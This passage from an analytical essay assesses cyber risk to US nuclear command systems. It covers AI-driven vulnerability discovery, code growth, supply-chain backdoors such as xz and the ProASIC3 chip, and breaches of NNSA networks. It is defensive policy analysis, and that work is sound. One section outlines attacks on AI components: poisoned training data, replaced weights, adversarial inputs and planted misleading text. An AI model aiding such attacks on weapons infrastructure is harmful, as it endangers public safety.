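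The two accounts could both be true, because the official did not say that the model failed to exploit the flaws later. Warner's account was secondhand, and the official's also rests on one person's word. The official's narrower claim is safer to rely on. Neither man said whether the test included any nuclear command system.

Even if Warner was right, the test is weak evidence about isolation. Intelligence agencies ran the model against their own networks, and nobody broke in from outside, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). The model in effect started inside the air gap. Jake Williams, a specialist quoted in IANS's *Mythos Finds Security Flaws on Govt Systems, Experts Warn Against Hype* (2026), said an attacker has to get onto a classified network before exploiting anything there. His colleague Aaron Turner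 recommended "extreme isolation" for systems that their owners can't update as fast as AI can produce exploits. Old launch equipment fits that description.

Another of the specialists, Adrian Sanabria, said the evidence showed that Mythos needs an expert's direction to find significant flaws. But some Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete working exploit the next morning. In any case, a government planning to attack nuclear command would have experts. SecurityWeek reports that more than 100 security specialists and executives told the Trump administration that Mythos models are "not uniquely good" at finding flaws and turning them into weapons.

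### How much isolation has to make up for

A simple calculation shows how the two protections combine:

chance of success = reach × find × effect

*Reach* is the chance that an attacker gets code or data into the system. *Find* is the chance that an attacker who has reached the system knows of a flaw in it and has a working exploit. *Effect* is the chance that the exploit then does what the attacker wants, such as delaying a launch order. The numbers below are invented because no public figures exist.

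| Situation | Reach | Find | Effect | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated and obscure | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attacker has AI | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 18 in 10,000 |
| Attacker has AI, owner halves reach | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 in 10,000 |

AI makes the attack 18 times more likely to succeed here, although the system is as isolated as before. Halving reach, perhaps by banning half of the devices that technicians bring in, would still leave the risk at nine times its old level. The owner would have to cut reach to about 0.001 to restore the old risk level. Cutting reach to a third and effect to a sixth would also work, because 3 × 6 = 18. The Air Force could also lower find by running the same models on its own code, provided it can repair flaws as fast as they turn up.

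Isolation becomes more valuable as obscurity fades. Suppose a new network link raises an attacker's chance of reaching a system from 0.02 to 0.2 and changes nothing else. If the chance of finding a flaw is 0.05, the link adds 9 in 10,000 to the chance of a successful attack. If the chance of finding a flaw is 0.9, the link adds 162 in 10,000. A connection that seemed an acceptable risk when few people could understand the equipment may therefore no longer be acceptable.

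The calculation is rougher than it looks because the three factors affect one another. Isolation makes flaws harder to find as well as systems harder to reach, and AI could make systems easier to reach by helping an attacker break into a contractor's ordinary office network. Some attacks hardly depend on finding flaws. Agent.btz, for example, relied on a Windows feature and a careless user rather than a new flaw.

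An attacker with the best available model would still need a copy of the code for the model to analyze, a way into the system, and knowledge of what an exploit would do. The copy might come from a supplier's computers, a discarded machine or a disloyal employee, and if the part is commercial, the attacker can buy one. A technician could provide the way in, as at Natanz.

Knowledge of the effect may be the hardest of these to get. Langner argues that Stuxnet's makers could not have learned enough about Natanz from its network traffic and computer settings. They must have understood the plant's design in depth and tested their program on a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. To attack the machines that controlled the centrifuges, they used no undiscovered flaws, only features that the manufacturer had built in on purpose. A model that was very good at finding bugs would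 have saved them little of this work.

Someone attacking a launch network would face a similar problem. They could learn from reconstructed code what makes a terminal crash, but not what the crew would do next or whether the order would arrive by another route. They would need little of this knowledge to cause confusion in one launch control center, but a great deal to stop a launch order that travels by radio, satellite and aircraft at the same time.

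## Does more software mean more ways in?

More software usually means more ways in, because longer programs tend to contain more flaws. But an attacker can use only the flaws they can reach, so a large system that exposes very little of its code to outside data may be safer than a small one that exposes nearly all of it.

### From missile computers to fighter jets

The first Minuteman missile entered service in 1962. Its guidance computer kept instructions and data together on a spinning disk that held 2,727 words of 24 bits each, or about 8 kilobytes. These details are public because the government later gave surplus computers to universities and other organizations, whose users shared programming tips. The Minuteman Computer Users Group's *D17B Computer Programming Manual* (1971) explains how to program the machine.

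The Minuteman III's computer had 14,137 words of memory, so little that programmers dropped features to save 47 words, according to *Inside the guidance system and computer of the Minuteman III nuclear missile* (2024). The Air Force used this guidance system until the early 2000s.

Aircraft software grew rapidly once memory became cheap. The F-35 fighter first flew 32 years after the F-16 and had 177 times as much code, according to GAO's guide to estimating costs. That is growth of about 18 percent a year. The F-35's software effort cost almost 300 times as much as the F-16's. Gizmodo reported that the F-35 needed nearly 10 million lines of code on board, compared with 5 million for the older F-22.

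The software for the Army's Future Combat Systems, a planned family of networked vehicles and sensors, was far larger. By 2008 it had reached 95.1 million lines of code, almost triple the 2003 estimate, according to Defense One's *GAO says FCS threatened by software bloat* (2008).

No comparable total is public for nuclear command systems, but the trend is clearly toward more digital components. *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Modernization* (Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2020) examined 46 programs in or related to the modernization effort and found that 41 were adding new or upgraded digital components.

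Software is appealing partly because it is faster to change. Epifanovskaya points out that a change requiring a few lines of code can take months to make on a custom chip.

### How line counts mislead

Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes a Lockheed Martin manager who gives a larger figure for the F-35, 19 million lines of code. That figure may include software on the ground, but the magazine doesn't explain what it covers. Comparing one aircraft's on-board code with another's total can make the growth look twice or half as fast as it was.

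Ozment and Schechter explain in *Milk or Wine* (2006) how they counted the code in OpenBSD, the security-minded operating system discussed earlier. They included only files written in C, removed comments, ignored spacing, and left out code for other types of processor. If a developer renamed a file, however, their method counted every line in it as new, which inflated the figures for three versions.

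Lines in different languages are not equivalent either. One line of C often becomes several machine instructions, while each word on the Minuteman's disk held one instruction or one piece of data. Dividing the F-35's 10 million lines by the Minuteman's 14,137 words gives about 700, which probably understates how much more the F-35's software does.

Counting only the code that a contractor wrote is a serious mistake when assessing a system's security. A message terminal might have 2,000 lines of its own code and run on an operating system with millions, and an attacker can exploit a flaw in either.

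Counts are more useful for tracking one project over time under the same counting rules. When a program's code triples in five years, as the Army program's did, its designers probably did not understand at the start what they were building. GAO called poor size estimates one of the main reasons large software-heavy programs fail.

### Why testers cannot try everything

The number of possible inputs is only part of the problem, because how a program responds to an input often also depends on what happened earlier. Suppose the imaginary message terminal recognizes ten kinds of message, its behavior depends on the order in which they arrive, and testers can try 1,000 sequences per second.

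- There are 10<sup>6</sup> sequences of six messages, which take about 17 minutes to test.
- There are 10<sup>12</sup> sequences of twelve messages, which take about 32 years.
- There are 10<sup>18</sup> sequences of eighteen messages, which take about 32 million years.

A computer a thousand times faster would let the testers add only three messages to each sequence. The calculation also leaves out the contents of the messages and the time between them.

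Adding software can increase the number of states a system can be in faster than it increases the amount of code. If a component with 1,000 possible states is connected to another with 1,000, the pair can have up to a million. Each component may pass its own tests and still fail in a combination that nobody tried. Epifanovskaya cites Toyota cars that kept accelerating after the driver had released the pedal. In 2013, a jury accepted expert testimony that the throttle software had entered a state its designers had not foreseen.

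Nuclear weapons pose an additional problem because most test versions differ from the real weapon. Engineers remove the nuclear explosive and add sensors, which requires changing the weapon's circuits. Malicious code could detect the difference and stay dormant until a real mission. By Epifanovskaya's account, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 did something similar. It looked up an internet address that did not exist and stayed inactive if it got an answer, which was treated as a sign that it was running on a researcher's test machine. She proposes building the sensors permanently into every weapon so that malicious code would have no difference to detect.

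### Counting flaws, and counting the ones within reach

Suppose an old launch network has 50,000 lines of code with 0.5 exploitable flaws per thousand lines. Its replacement has 5 million lines, but better programmers and tools have cut the rate to 0.1 per thousand.

Old: 50 × 0.5 = 25 flaws

New: 5,000 × 0.1 = 500 flaws

The new code has one-fifth as many flaws per thousand lines as the old code, but the system has twenty times as many flaws in total, 500 instead of 25, because it has a hundred times as much code. To get the total back to 25, the programmers would have to cut the rate from 0.1 to 0.005 flaws per thousand lines.

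These rates are invented, but real ones give some idea of the range. Ozment and Schechter cite an estimate that well-written code has three to six defects per thousand lines, though most defects are not security flaws. In OpenBSD, people had reported an average of 0.0066 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, and the worst version had 0.033. The average is close to the target of 0.005, but it counts only reported flaws, and OpenBSD's developers cared unusually strongly about security.

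The total number of flaws matters less than how many an attacker can reach. Anyone who can send the system a message can reach a flaw in the code that reads incoming messages, but an attacker may have to be at the machine to reach one in the code that prints maintenance reports.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues compared 263 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD with 1,630 in the Firefox browser. The two sets could do similar kinds of damage, but Firefox's were easier to exploit because attackers could use them remotely without logging in. Browsers read pages written by strangers, so much of their code is exposed.

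The old launch network may be exposed in a similar way, since a short program that does little except read messages has few places to hide a flaw from outsiders. Assume that 20 of its 25 flaws are within reach. Engineers have divided the new system into compartments, as on DARPA's helicopter, and only 10 of its 500 flaws are within reach. If the attacker has probability *p* of finding and being able to use any particular one, the chance of having at least one out of *n* is:

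1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| System | Total flaws | Reachable flaws | Chance if *p* = 5% | Chance if *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old network | 25 | 20 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| New, in compartments | 500 | 10 | 40% | 99.9% |
| New, after someone connects the maintenance network | 500 | 150 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Any system with one reachable flaw | any | 1 | 5% | 50% |

When *p* is 5 percent, the larger system is safer until someone adds a connection. The connection exposes 140 existing flaws without creating any new ones.

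The last column roughly represents an attacker with a strong AI model and a copy of the code. Against this attacker, cutting the reachable flaws from 20 to 10 achieves almost nothing, and the owner has to get close to zero to make a real difference. This favors making the exposed code short enough to verify, even if the rest of the system stays large. The formula oversimplifies by treating each flaw as independent, because a programmer who makes a mistake once often repeats it elsewhere.

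### Does code get safer with age?

Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether time removes most of the flaws in old equipment, as its supporters often assume. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla could not rule out that people keep finding vulnerabilities in a given program at a constant rate. If they do, years of patching would do little to reduce the number that remain.

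Ozment and Schechter thought his data were too imprecise about when each flaw had first appeared. They collected 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD over seven and a half years and traced each one by hand to the version that introduced it. When that period began in May 1998, 87 of them were already present. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop.

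The improvement was slow. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the original flaws, and by one statistical estimate, about a third were still undiscovered at the end of the study. Line for line, old code was no worse than new code. Code from the original release made up 61 percent of the final version and accounted for 62 percent of the reported flaws. The study found no significant link between the size of a change and the number of flaws it introduced, but with only eight versions to compare, it could easily have missed one.

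Shi and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 2020 and also found that the system became more secure over time, although newer programmers did not necessarily write safer code.

In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) measured how long it took for someone to disclose the first exploitable flaw, and then the second, in 700 releases of 38 popular programs. In 62 percent of releases, the first wait was longer than the second, even though ordinary bugs turn up fastest just after release. The median time to the first flaw, a period they called the "honeymoon", was 110 days.

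They attribute this to the time attackers need to learn a new system. The findings on reused code support this explanation. In 77 percent of cases, the first flaw disclosed in a release also affected earlier versions. When the first flaw was in new code, the honeymoon was almost twice as long relative to the wait for the second flaw. Access to the source code seemed to matter less than one might expect, since open-source programs had slightly longer honeymoons than closed ones (115 days against 98).

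The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Flaws slowly run out if people keep looking for and fixing them, but a system nobody has studied can look secure for a while whatever its quality. Both studies could measure only how often people reported flaws, not how many remained. Ozment and Schechter acknowledged that the reporting rate depends on how hard people look and how skilled they are.

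AI changed both of those in 2026. The OpenBSD flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found was 27 years old, so it entered the code around the time the first study began. It went unnoticed throughout the study and two more decades of review. One flaw does not refute the conclusion, because the statistical model estimated that about 40 of the original flaws were left. The several dozen other findings from the same search are stronger evidence against it. People reported an average of about 12 OpenBSD vulnerabilities a year between 1998 and 2020. If at least half of the AI's findings were real vulnerabilities, it found more than a typical year's worth in a single project.

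The rate of reports therefore seems to have fallen both because fewer flaws remained and because human searchers were limited in what they could find. Software can still become safer with age, perhaps faster than before, if its owner repairs the flaws that the models find, but without repairs attackers only have more time to exploit them.

The honeymoon is probably shorter now. Clark and colleagues tied it to the months people need to learn a program, and an AI model can work through unfamiliar code overnight. Their data end in 2008, so this is an inference from the models' speed, not a measurement. It also applies only to code that an attacker can obtain. A launch program that has never left a classified network may still get its honeymoon, but a commercial operating system underneath it would not.

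Decades without a publicly reported flaw in SACCS or similar networks are very weak evidence that they have none. Anyone could study OpenBSD, and many skilled people did. Few people outside the Air Force and its contractors could have searched the launch network, and anyone who did would not have published what they found.

### Sentinel's unfinished software

The new ICBM, Sentinel, is the obvious system to apply this arithmetic to, but neither the Air Force nor the main contractor, Northrop Grumman, appears to have published an estimate of how much code it will contain.

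The program itself may not have had a firm figure in early 2026. In February, GAO reported that the Air Force and the contractor had not finalized the software's design or the metrics for tracking its development, and were redoing the delivery schedule. Progress was slower than expected, and program officials were concerned that the contractor might not finish the software in time.

Metrics of this kind usually include how much code the program expects to need, how many defects testers are finding, and what share of the requirements has passed its tests. Without agreed measures, managers will struggle to tell whether the software is growing out of control, as it did in Future Combat Systems. Dumbacher and Stoutland recommend that digital systems meet clear thresholds for security and reliability before they join the nuclear forces, and a program cannot enforce those thresholds until it has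 decided how to measure both.

Sentinel's launch support system is further along. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Northrop Grumman Clears Design Review for Sentinel’s Launch Support System* describes it as a "digital command and control infrastructure". The system has passed its critical design review, and Northrop Grumman can now build the hardware and install it at a test site in California. One subsystem can be ready before the software for the whole weapon is settled, so this is consistent with GAO's account. But the hardware could limit what the software designers can change later.

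GAO said the restructuring allows the program to correct earlier mistakes, including in its software tools and processes. The Air Force could also use the delay to limit how much code may handle a launch order, while the design is still open.

That opportunity may soon end. Wolfe (2026) reported on December 5, 2026, in *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*, that the Pentagon was close to approving full development again. Delay also has dangers, since a late program is under pressure to save time. Dumbacher and Stoutland warn that pushing to meet cost and schedule targets sometimes reduces performance and reliability.

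### AI as a component nobody can read

Nearly a quarter of the programs in Dumbacher and Stoutland's sample involved automation or machine learning, and they expected planning tools for nuclear options to use it. A line count is almost meaningless for such tools. The program that runs a neural network may be short enough to read in a day, but the network's behavior depends on its weights, which are millions or billions of numbers set during training. An engineer could inspect every line and every weight and still not know which satellite images would make the network report a missile launch.

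Testing can't cover every image that launch-detection software might receive. A black-and-white image of only 16 by 16 pixels has 2<sup>256</sup> possible versions, and real sensors produce far more detailed images. Formal verification is difficult too, because nobody can write an exact specification of what a missile launch looks like in every kind of weather.

An AI component also gives attackers more ways in. They might tamper with the training data, replace the file of weights, or design an input that the model misreads. A language model that summarizes intelligence reports may take in text that an adversary wrote to mislead it. Signed code would protect the file of weights but would not help with poisoned training data or deceptive reports. A model is also harder to repair than ordinary software, because retraining it to fix one mistake can change its behavior elsewhere, so testers have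 to start again.

Officials and outside experts describe the current role of AI differently. Shanahan (2025), a retired Air Force general, wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. Yet he also quoted STRATCOM's promise to use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", and Global Strike Command says it already uses machine learning to detect intruders on its networks. Shanahan may have had a narrower idea of direct use in mind, but by the ordinary meaning of the words, AI is already entering these systems.

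Shanahan is more concerned about AI outside the formal network, in intelligence analysis, conventional weapons and planning. Errors there could pass from one system to another, and people under extreme time pressure tend to trust a machine's output. Leaders may not know that a model has influenced their briefing, so he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options.

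## Commercial components and global supply chains

Most of the chips and much of the software in a modern weapon come from companies that did not design them for weapons. Even a simple message terminal would depend on the work of thousands of people its builders do not know.

### Why nuclear programs buy commercial parts

According to Borja, commercial parts usually cost less than custom ones, do more, are easier to get and need less testing. Militaries also often have no alternative. In the early 1960s, missiles and spacecraft were the main market for integrated circuits, so chipmakers designed for them. Today's chipmakers sell mostly to companies that make phones, cars and computers, and few will keep a production line open for a few hundred military chips. Commercial software is used too, including in Windows-based systems on Britain's missile submarines.

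An attacker can buy the same commercial part that a nuclear command system uses, take it apart and practice on it for as long as necessary. They would first have to steal a custom terminal or its design to do the same with it.

The part's maker also decides when to issue updates and when to stop. Missile maintenance needs approval from higher authority, so Borja expects known flaws to last much longer in weapons than in office computers. Some flaws have no complete fix. In January 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of flaws in the way almost all modern processors carry out instructions. Software patches only partly fixed these flaws, and owners could not switch to safer chips because every chip on the market at the time was vulnerable.

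Commercial parts often come without records of how the maker designed them or which safety standards it followed. Even complete records may not apply if the buyer uses the part in conditions the maker never intended. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case because most of their electronics sit unpowered for decades and must then work perfectly for a short, demanding sequence. JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the government, warned that commercial electronics in nuclear weapons may age in ways that are hard to predict, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Aging Electronics May Limit Nuke Reliability*.

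### One chip, from design to disposal

Suppose the imaginary message terminal checks the authentication tags on launch orders with a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the customer can configure after the factory has made it. Errors or tampering could enter at each of these points:

1. **Design.** The chip company buys ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms and may not know everything they do. A dishonest employee could add a hidden function.
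2. **Fabrication.** A factory, often in another country, prints the design onto silicon with a set of stencils called masks. Someone could alter a mask.
3. **Testing.** Engineers test the chip through a special port. The company should lock the port's most powerful functions before selling the chip, but it may forget or decide not to.
4. **Distribution.** A broker may sell used, rejected or fake chips as new. The usual motive is money, but the chips can still fail early.
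5. **Assembly.** One firm solders the chip to a circuit board, another builds the board into a radio, and the main contractor puts the radio in the terminal. The contractor may never learn who made the chip.
6. **Configuration.** An engineer loads the file that tells the chip how to check a tag. A mistake in that file can make a perfect chip accept a forged order.
7. **Repair and disposal.** A technician may install a counterfeit replacement. A discarded chip may still contain its configuration, even if someone has erased it.

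The civilian nuclear industry has a similar problem. Eggers (2020) found that the industry had made great progress in protecting nuclear facilities but that the supply chain for their digital equipment remained vulnerable.

### One software library, from volunteer to terminal

A library is ready-made code that other programs use. The terminal's programmers might use a free one to unpack compressed messages. A few volunteers maintain it and accept changes from people they have never met, so a stranger can introduce a flaw by accident or on purpose. The library may also rely on other libraries maintained by other volunteers.

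The volunteers then publish a release package, which should match the code that everyone can read online. In 2024, the package for xz, a widely used compression library, contained a backdoor, or secret way in. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had spent about two years winning the trust of the library's overworked maintainer, then hid the backdoor partly in test files and partly in a script that appeared only in the release package. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it after noticing that logins on a test machine took half a second too long. By then it had reached mostly test versions of Linux, but it would probably have spread much further if Freund had not investigated the delay.

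Next, someone compiles the library into machine code, and an intruder on the computer used for compiling can change the result without touching the source code. The contractor copies the compiled library, perhaps an outdated version, into the terminal's program, and a technician installs the program from a laptop. Years later, a researcher may announce a flaw in the library, but by then the contractor may have forgotten that the terminal contains that library.

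### What the Inspector General found

The Pentagon requires its programs to identify their critical components, buy custom military chips from accredited suppliers, and test critical components for malicious changes. The DoD Inspector General's *Air Force Space Command Supply Chain Risk Management of Strategic Capabilities* (2018) examined whether the command was doing this for four systems, including the SBIRS warning satellites and the Family of Advanced Beyond Line-of-Sight Terminals (FAB-T), which carry nuclear orders. It concluded that an adversary had an "opportunity to infiltrate" the supply chain and sabotage critical hardware or software.

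The auditors looked most closely at the fifth and sixth SBIRS satellites. The program office's list of critical components named whole assemblies but not the chips inside them. When the auditors asked what one assembly contained, the office did not have the information. The contract did not require the main contractor to provide it, so the office would have had to request it, perhaps at extra cost.

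The contract listed 58 custom chips, but only to exempt them from the rules on trusted suppliers. Officials knew of no waiver that allowed this. They said they had wanted to use the same vendors and parts as on the previous two satellites. The contract still called for a questionnaire to assess the risk from each chip. The office could produce only three completed questionnaires, and none of their part numbers matched any of the 58 chips.

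The office also had no list of critical software or firmware, the software built into hardware devices. The auditors asked for the names and nationalities of the people who wrote the software, and the office could not supply them. When it asked intelligence analysts to assess the suppliers of one assembly, it gave them only the main contractor's name and address. It marked every critical component as high priority, from complex assemblies to ordinary commercial network switches.

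The review of FAB-T was more limited, and most of the auditors' concerns are blacked out in the published version. In the program's favor, its requests to the intelligence analysts contained enough information for them to assess its suppliers.

The audit's public text does not report any tampering with parts. Todd Harrison, a defense budget specialist quoted by Breaking Defense, noted that the audit was about whether the command had followed policy. This limits what the audit proves, but an office that cannot say which chips it bought would also struggle to notice a bad one. Space Command agreed to all the recommendations and set deadlines that ran to March 2020. Both satellites are now in orbit, so their chips can no longer be replaced.

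The Pentagon still seems to have poor visibility into its suppliers. *The Pentagon Doesn't Need to Reinvent Supply Chain Transparency* (Caldwell, 2026) describes Washington as "scrambling to understand" its defense industry.

### The backdoor in a "military" chip

In May 2012, news spread that researchers had caught China hiding a backdoor in a chip used by the US military. The chip was the ProASIC3, an FPGA from Actel, an American company that Microsemi, also American, had acquired. Actel had advertised that nobody could read a customer's configuration from the chip.

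The story came from a draft of *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (Skorobogatov and Woods, 2012). The researchers had sent commands to the chip's test port and found undocumented functions, one of which required a secret 128-bit key. By measuring tiny changes in the chip's power use, they recovered the key in about a day, which they estimated would have taken 2,000 years with standard equipment. The key let them read the supposedly unreadable configuration and reprogram protected parts of the chip. No patch could fix the flaw because the function was in the silicon.

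Robert Graham, a security specialist, replied within days in Errata Security's *Bogus story* (2012). He accepted that the backdoor existed but saw no evidence that China had put it there or that anyone meant harm. Developers often leave debugging functions in finished products, and he estimated that half of industrial control computers had a backdoor of this kind. He argued that a factory would find it extremely difficult to add such a complex function to someone else's design, though it might be able to switch on one that the designer had disabled. He also noted that "military" mostly meant the chip could work at higher temperatures.

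Graham later conceded that a factory could make some changes more cheaply than he had thought. He also accepted that a reader had a strong argument against Actel's marketing, because the company had sold the chip as one that could not be read.

Microsemi denied that the chip had any feature designed to bypass a customer's security. Its statement, reported in SecurityWeek's *Chinese Chip Maker Comments on Backdoor Found on Chip* (the company is not Chinese), added that the researchers had needed to connect special equipment to the chip's pins. But Skorobogatov and Woods had found traces of the function in Actel's design software, which is strong evidence that the designers knew about it. Skorobogatov, in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, writes that Microsemi later confirmed it was a factory test interface. He also says that the researchers never accused China, although a letter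 on the same page stresses that the chip was "manufactured in China".

The two sides agreed on more than the headlines suggested. Skorobogatov and Woods called an undocumented command a backdoor only if it opened data the chip was supposed to protect. A test function can meet that definition even if its designers meant no harm. Graham was probably right that this was not sabotage, but the function was still deliberate and dangerous, as the researchers said.

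Someone investigating a suspicious chip should therefore check whether the function appears in the maker's design files. If it does, it is probably a design feature, and every chip of that type is likely to have it. The researchers found the same backdoor in every other Actel and Microsemi product they analyzed. If the function appears only in chips from one factory or batch, sabotage becomes much more likely, and the owner may be able to keep the other chips. An attacker who has the key can do the same damage in either case.

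The discovery also weakens Forden's proposal to protect weapons with keys generated from tiny differences between chips. Skorobogatov and Woods argue that such keys give little protection if a backdoor lets an attacker read and alter the logic that uses them.

### Two break-ins at the nuclear weapons agency

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, designs, builds and maintains US nuclear warheads but does not run the network that carries launch orders. Hackers have twice reached NNSA computers through commercial software.

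The first case became public in December 2020. Hackers, whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, had altered updates to Orion, a network-management program made by SolarWinds. Because of the weakness of signed code described earlier, customers' computers accepted the updates as genuine: SolarWinds had signed them with its own key. About 18,000 customers received the altered updates.

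Enterprise Security Tech reported that investigators found suspicious activity on networks at Sandia and Los Alamos, two of the nuclear weapons laboratories, and at the Office of Secure Transportation, which moves nuclear weapons and materials by road. The Department of Energy's *DOE Update on Cyber Incident Related to Solar Winds Compromise* (2020) stated that the malware was only on business networks and had not affected NNSA's essential national security functions. The department had disconnected the vulnerable software. The update came early in the investigation, when officials were also saying they might not know for weeks whether the hackers had gained access to anything.

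The second case involved SharePoint, a Microsoft program for sharing documents. By July 7, 2025, hackers were exploiting flaws in the version that customers run on their own servers. Microsoft released a patch the next day, but the hackers found a way around it, ProPublica reported. The attack reached the Department of Energy on July 18, a day before Microsoft issued better fixes. According to *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025), Microsoft blamed three Chinese groups for attacks on SharePoint, and NNSA was one of hundreds of victims.

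The department's spokesman confirmed that the attack had affected NNSA, but only "a very small number of systems", and said he knew of no loss of sensitive or classified information. He attributed the limited impact to the department's wide use of Microsoft's cloud service, which the flaws did not affect.

The trade publication CSO Online later reported that one of the places the hackers had entered was the Kansas City plant that makes about 80 percent of the non-nuclear parts in US nuclear weapons. Its report, quoted in Slashdot's *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, relied partly on an unnamed source, who said that NSA staff were at the plant by early August. The report left open whether the intruders were Chinese government hackers or Russian criminals. ExecutiveBiz's *Foreign Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws to Breach US Nuclear Weapons Plant* describes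 a break-in to the plant's IT systems. No public account says the hackers reached its production machinery, which was probably isolated.

Both cases show that an attacker can get inside organizations that design, build and move nuclear weapons without attacking each one separately, though neither shows that anyone altered a weapon or reached a launch network. Even unclassified office files could reveal which suppliers make which parts, which an attacker would need to know to tamper with the right chip.

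ProPublica also found that a team in China had maintained SharePoint for years, including the version the hackers attacked. Microsoft said that an engineer in the United States supervised the team and that managers reviewed its code. There is no public evidence that the team had any part in the attack, but most customers probably did not know where the team worked.

### What the countermeasures can catch

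A *trusted foundry* is a chip factory that the Pentagon has accredited. It makes tampering during fabrication much harder, but it will still build any flaws in the design into the chip. A trusted foundry would have reproduced the ProASIC3's test function unchanged. Borja adds that even a domestic factory probably uses machinery or parts from abroad. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, or NTI, notes that secure foundries make some key military chips, but most chips in military systems are commercial products from global supply chains. Bringing that production back to the United States would be enormously expensive and probably take years.

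An executive order from July 2026 makes it harder for contractors to buy critical minerals and other materials from prohibited foreign suppliers, according to *New executive order tightens defense supply chain waiver rules* (Renshaw, 2026). The order reduces foreign governments' influence over the supply chain but does not address mistakes by approved suppliers.

Parts inspection works best against crude fakes. Losey and Gould (2022) report in *Fake parts* that the Pentagon was developing new tests for these in 2022. Deliberate sabotage is harder to find. Skorobogatov and Woods describe three ways to look for it. Engineers can take a chip apart layer by layer, which is slow and expensive and destroys the chip. They can feed it test inputs, but these will probably miss sabotage with a rare trigger. They can also compare its power use, timing or radio emissions with those of a chip they trust,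 if they have such a chip and sensitive enough equipment.

Inspecting only a sample of chips can also miss tampering. Suppose someone has tampered with 10 chips in a batch of 1,000, and inspectors take apart 50. They have about a 40 percent chance of examining at least one of the bad chips. If there is only one bad chip, the chance is 5 percent.

A *software bill of materials* lists every library and other component in a program, with its version. Its value became clear in December 2021, when researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a library for recording what a program does. Many organizations spent weeks working out which of their programs contained it. With an accurate list, they could have found out in minutes. But the list does not show whether a component is safe, and a customer's list would have correctly identified the compromised SolarWinds update as genuine. An attacker who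 stole the list could also use it to choose which libraries to study.

*Reproducible builds* can reveal tampering during compilation. Several people compile the same source code on separate computers and check that the results match, byte for byte. Programmers first have to remove harmless differences, such as recorded compilation times. If SolarWinds had compared its build with one from an independent, uninfected computer, it would probably have caught the intruders. The method can't detect malicious source code, because every computer compiles it in the same way. Two people who compiled the altered xz package would have got matching copies of the backdoor. To find it, they would also have had to compare the package with the public code.

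### Does AI help the buyer or the attacker more?

A buyer and an attacker who own the same product can both search it with AI. The buyer's disadvantage is that it has to find nearly every usable flaw, while the attacker needs only one that the buyer missed. Suppose a product has 20 flaws that an attacker could reach, and each side has an 80 percent chance of finding any particular one. For each flaw, the chance that only the attacker finds it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The chance that this happens at least once is:

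1 − (1 − 0.16)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 97 percent

If the buyer searches hard enough to find each flaw 99 percent of the time, the figure falls to about 15 percent. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the two searches are independent. In practice, similar models probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the buyer. Whether a search finds a particular flaw still depends partly on luck, as it did in Anthropic's search of OpenBSD.

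The buyer also has some advantages. It can search the product for flaws before installing it, demand the source code and design records as a condition of purchase, remove features it doesn't need, or buy something else. A commercial supplier may refuse to share its code with a small customer, but Claude Mythos Preview has found flaws in commercial software without the source code.

These advantages shrink after installation. An attacker can search the same product again whenever a better AI model appears, so the buyer has to repeat its own search each time and fix what it finds. A supplier's public patch also helps the attacker, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed while the nuclear system waits for the patch to be certified. AI therefore probably favors a careful buyer before installation and a patient attacker afterwards, unless the owner can repair flaws quickly.

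### Is popular code better tested?

The best argument for commercial and open-source code is that many more people test it than test custom code. Millions of users run into its ordinary faults, and researchers compete to find its security flaws. AI companies have also searched well-known software such as OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux and reported what they found. For a custom launch terminal, the Air Force or its contractor has to do all the searching. The Pentagon's own tests of new weapons, which GAO reviewed in 2018, found serious flaws in nearly every major program tested, so there is little reason to think that custom military code is safer by default.

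Few people may examine even widely used code. In 2014, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that let attackers read private data from the memory of a large share of the world's web servers. The flaw had been there for about two years. Only a handful of people maintained the library, most of them part-time. Attackers also have more reason to study widely used code, because one flaw can expose thousands of targets.

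The argument is most convincing for encryption. Cryptographers have attacked the standard methods in public for decades, and an engineer who invents a private method usually makes mistakes that a specialist would spot. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose operating system, because a launch terminal would use a small fraction of the code but inherit the flaws in the rest. The terminal's designers could use a standard encryption method from a small library with a proof and write their own short program to decide which orders to accept.

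## Communications satellites and their ground stations

If STRATCOM sent a launch order by satellite to the imaginary message terminal, the order would depend on four kinds of equipment. An attacker could do different damage by compromising each one.

| Part of the link | What it does | What an attacker in control of it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | Receives the order and retransmits it through beams aimed at its users | Turn off the radio, aim a beam elsewhere or waste fuel |
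| Control station | Sends commands to the satellite and manages its encryption keys | Do the same damage with genuine commands |
| Network | Decides which terminals may connect and how much capacity each one gets | Shut out particular terminals or hold up their messages |
| User terminal | Turns the radio signal into a message for the crew | Discard or garble orders at one site, or at every site with the same software |

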